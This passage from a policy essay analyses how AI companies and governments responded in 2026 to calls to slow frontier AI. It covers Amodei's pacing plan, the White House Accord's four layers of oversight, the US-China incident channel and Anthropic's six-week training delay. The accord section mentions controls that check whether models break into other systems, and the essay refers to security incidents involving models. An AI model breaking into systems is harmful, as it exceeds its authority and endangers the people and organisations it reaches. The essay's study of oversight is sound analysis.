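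OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed to its June research. Neither company said in its endorsement that it would change its own speed.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligent AI, thought the signatories were still "softpedaling". By his account, some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20%, and others at more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it could provide. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks" because the public could read it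 as fixing today's security problems, while many signatories were thinking of permanently losing control of AI. He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, but replied that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. He was probably right, though leaving the word out made the list of signatories less informative. Schulman hoped the statement would help establish common knowledge. It established that more than a thousand people in the industry wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many of them would slow down now, or on what terms.

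Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether such a list could work. One argued that staff letters succeed when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023, and that this one was aimed at a government unlikely to listen. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such lists very useful because officials know that they don't know what is important, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Events over the next two months partly supported both views. The Trump administration opened talks with China about the risks of AI but continued to resist new safety rules at home.

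### One commitment and two requests

Amodei's position changed during the year. In a January essay, he argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. On 12 September, he wrote that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the summer's most serious security incident, which involved OpenAI's models, and thought every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

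His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
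3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step, letting others check on it, is the only one Anthropic committed to regardless of what its rivals did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness helps pacing to last. Only the second and third steps would limit anyone's speed, and both depend on other people.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed the call to slow frontier AI development. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026), Roger Cheng called it a rare moment of agreement between competing laboratories, but added that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Policymakers had mixed reactions, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

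Altman's reply was more informative than a general endorsement because he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and outsiders can find out whether evaluators have arrived. A rival could learn much less from a company's agreement that the industry should slow down, since the company could agree and still move at almost any speed. Musk's support was striking because his company had been the notable absentee in July. But he had also called for a pause in 2023 and launched a competitor within four months, so rivals had good reason to wait and see what he did.

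Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. It had therefore started to keep its promise less than three months after making it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

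- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The agreement leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law but creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

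None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Zachary Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could comply with all four layers while training larger models than ever, as long as it monitored those models carefully.

The third layer resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, but it requires less. An auditor can visit once a year and examine what the company chooses to show, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the company all the time. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu read as treating the job as done. One risk of a weak agreement is that opponents of stronger rules can cite it as proof that nothing more is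 needed, even if supporters present it as a first step.

The accord originally had no deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the government's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the audits have no completion deadline.

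Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had been suspicious of an antitrust exemption, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting. His presence may reassure company lawyers that competitors can safely discuss at least auditors and internal controls, but it is little evidence about whether they could safely agree to slow down.

The companies also have wide freedom in choosing auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, pointed out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could assess controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of its report. Schellman sells this kind of audit, so Desai has an interest in high standards for auditors. But the gap is real, and it matters for coordination as well as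 safety, because an audit can reassure a rival only if the rival knows what the auditor examined and trusts the auditor to report bad news.

### A channel to Beijing

A few days before the accord, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments announced the agreement in almost identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts side by side. The main difference is that the American version refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Both governments said they would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and hold the next round of talks by the end of November. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presented the dialogue and the channel as a consensus reached during Xi's visit.

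The channel came out of talks between economic officials in New York before the summit. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two countries decided to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear what kind of incident would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

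Some people have aptly compared an AI channel for exchanging warnings to the Cold War hotline. The 1963 hotline helped the United States and the Soviet Union avoid accidental war, but it didn't limit their weapons. An AI channel could even make racing slightly more attractive, because helping to contain accidents makes racing less dangerous. It could also have the opposite effect over time, if officials who get used to exchanging warnings come to trust each other enough to discuss limits.

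The July signatories had asked for international work on tools to pace AI. The channel is international, but it has no stated connection with pacing. It does involve the United States and China. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued when he signed the July statement that a slowdown wouldn't need to start as a global agreement, because those two countries "seem like all you'd need to begin with".

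Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down appeals for closer cooperation. A Chinese official could have concluded from the summit that the US government was worried, and from the remarks that followed that it meant to win anyway. Xi's statement doesn't commit China to anything, since almost every government and company says it wants humans to stay in control.

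Amodei welcomed the channel in November, but he also wanted the United States to hold "the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese government will want to cooperate on those terms only if it values a safer race more than catching up. The Fudan University researchers who distrusted Anthropic's offer in June would probably think the terms confirmed their suspicions.

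### What Anthropic did alone

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Within hours of the essay's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits. But Amodei also disclosed in the essay two things that Anthropic was doing without waiting for a law.

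The first change was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model, the long initial stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Avery Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would be half of a three-month lead.

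The second was a waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. According to Michael Parekh in *AI* (2026), Reuters noted that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law.

The difference between the two figures suggests how much longer Anthropic would be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too. Together, the figures make an unusually precise conditional offer, since most offers in the AI race have had no numbers. The numbers also make the promise easier to check, because anyone with inside access can count the days between the end of training and the model's first use in research.

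Anthropic can't get back the weeks it delayed, so if those weeks matter, a company committed to racing would give up a lot by using such a delay to deceive its rivals. But a company can keep improving its methods while it waits, so the model may arrive six weeks later and better than it would have been. The account of the delay also comes from Anthropic itself. Its embedded evaluators could make the signal stronger by confirming when pretraining started and what the company did in the meantime.

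Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. The rise does not settle whether the essay was marketing, and a single morning's trading is weak evidence anyway.

Anthropic says it competes at the frontier to draw other companies into a race to the top on safety. Mowshowitz's deeper objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that this also draws them into a faster race to superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

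Amodei's evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its competitors an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care. Even if Amodei is right, competition for recruits spreads whatever attracts talented staff, so it would spread a slowdown only if those staff preferred to work for a slower company.

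### What happened to the pace

These are the clearest cases in which a company did something, or promised something specific, after the warnings of 2026:

| Action | Company | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some training for two weeks in August | OpenAI | Yes, briefly |
| Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Anthropic, with a promise from OpenAI to match it | No, but it would help rivals to verify a limit |
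| Agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December | The accord's six signatories | No |
| Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Yes |
| Adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones | Anthropic | Yes, slightly |

Most of the activity concerned oversight, and the slowdowns lasted for weeks. Rivals have begun to coordinate on inspection, but not yet on slowing down. OpenAI followed Anthropic's lead when it said it would match the company on evaluators, but neither training delay was a response to a rival's. OpenAI paused in August because of its own model, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as the company's own decision.

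Meanwhile, the companies kept competing. Google introduced a new Gemini model in October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new flagship in November, and the industry kept spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. According to Basu, while OpenAI's president was at the White House signing a safety pledge on 29 September, the day of the accord, the company was unveiling products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

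The companies' continued fundraising for the next stage of the race shows that their statements had not given any of them enough confidence in the others to stop. The statements may still have been sincere, because a company that would stop if its rivals did would also keep racing while they race.

The US government's public position had changed even less. Companies that ask Washington to slow everyone down face a government that has repeatedly vowed to win the AI race. In June the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called Trump the most "forward leaning" president on innovation in American history and praised him for removing President Biden's AI policies. On the morning of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI.

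Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh notes. More companies are also asking for binding rules. Microsoft, which had not signed the accord, warned in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) that companies and countries were in a race "without rules". It called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a discussion of whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. Like most of the requests in 2026, this one leaves the company free to continue at full speed until a law takes effect.

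### Have the critics had an answer?

Sacks had dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and Anthropic partly met that challenge with its delay. It slowed down alone, before any law required it to, and by an amount its chief executive considered significant.

Amodei's proposal also fits poorly with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted protection from regulation would probably ask Congress to override state laws and to shield it from lawsuits as long as it followed the federal rules. Amodei argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further in most areas. He also says complying with that law should not protect AI companies from liability for the harm they cause.

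Sacks still has a case, because six weeks is a short time and rules can protect large companies even when their supporters mean well. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford embedded evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. Desai, who supports independent audits, warned that smaller developers might be unable to pay for them if the standards are too demanding.

### Statements or incidents?

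It is hard to tell how much the statements contributed to these changes, because several security incidents at AI companies became public during the same months. Amodei named one of them as a reason for his September essay. The staff published their July statement about a week after OpenAI disclosed that incident, and Nolan describes the industry as rattled by the news. Mascellino links the accord's language about models that break into other systems to disclosures by three of its signatories. OpenAI's two-week pause also followed an incident.

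Earlier events support the same conclusion. Prominent people issued stark warnings in 2023 and 2025, when there had been no comparable incidents, and no leading company announced a training delay in response. The comparison with 2026 is imperfect, though, because the models of 2026 were also far more capable, so companies had more to fear and, if Amodei is right about the models of 2023, more to gain from extra time.

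The government also interfered with companies' plans without an open letter to prompt it. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement, the Trump administration restricted frontier models with few clear rules. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions affected releases rather than training, but they held back products from two leading companies for longer than OpenAI's voluntary pause held back its training.

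The statements probably influenced the form of the response more than whether there was one. Incidents explain why people wanted more checks on AI companies, but not why Anthropic and OpenAI both chose evaluators embedded inside the company, as Amodei had specifically proposed. The accord's auditors are weaker evidence of his influence, because outside audits are a standard remedy that the White House could have thought of without him. The evidence is weaker still for the China channel. The channel followed weeks of public calls for tighter regulation, but economic officials had been negotiating it before a summit that also covered trade and Iran.

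Anthropic's six-week delay is the change that statements most plausibly helped to bring about. Amodei said that no incident had caused it. He had published an essay eleven weeks earlier telling the whole industry that it was moving too fast, so his own staff would have noticed if Anthropic had started its next model as early as it could. Looking inconsistent to them would have been an audience cost, and avoiding it may have been a reason for the delay. But Amodei may have ordered the delay simply because he believed what he wrote, in which case he would have done so even without publishing the essay.

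Better evidence would come from a company that slowed down because a rival had, or that kept to a delay after the incidents had faded from the news. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January, the same month the accord's signatories are supposed to have their first internal standards in place. If the other companies use Anthropic's six-week delay to move ahead, its leaders will have less reason to volunteer for another. If one of them announces its own delay, the industry will have its first example of one company reciprocating another's delay.
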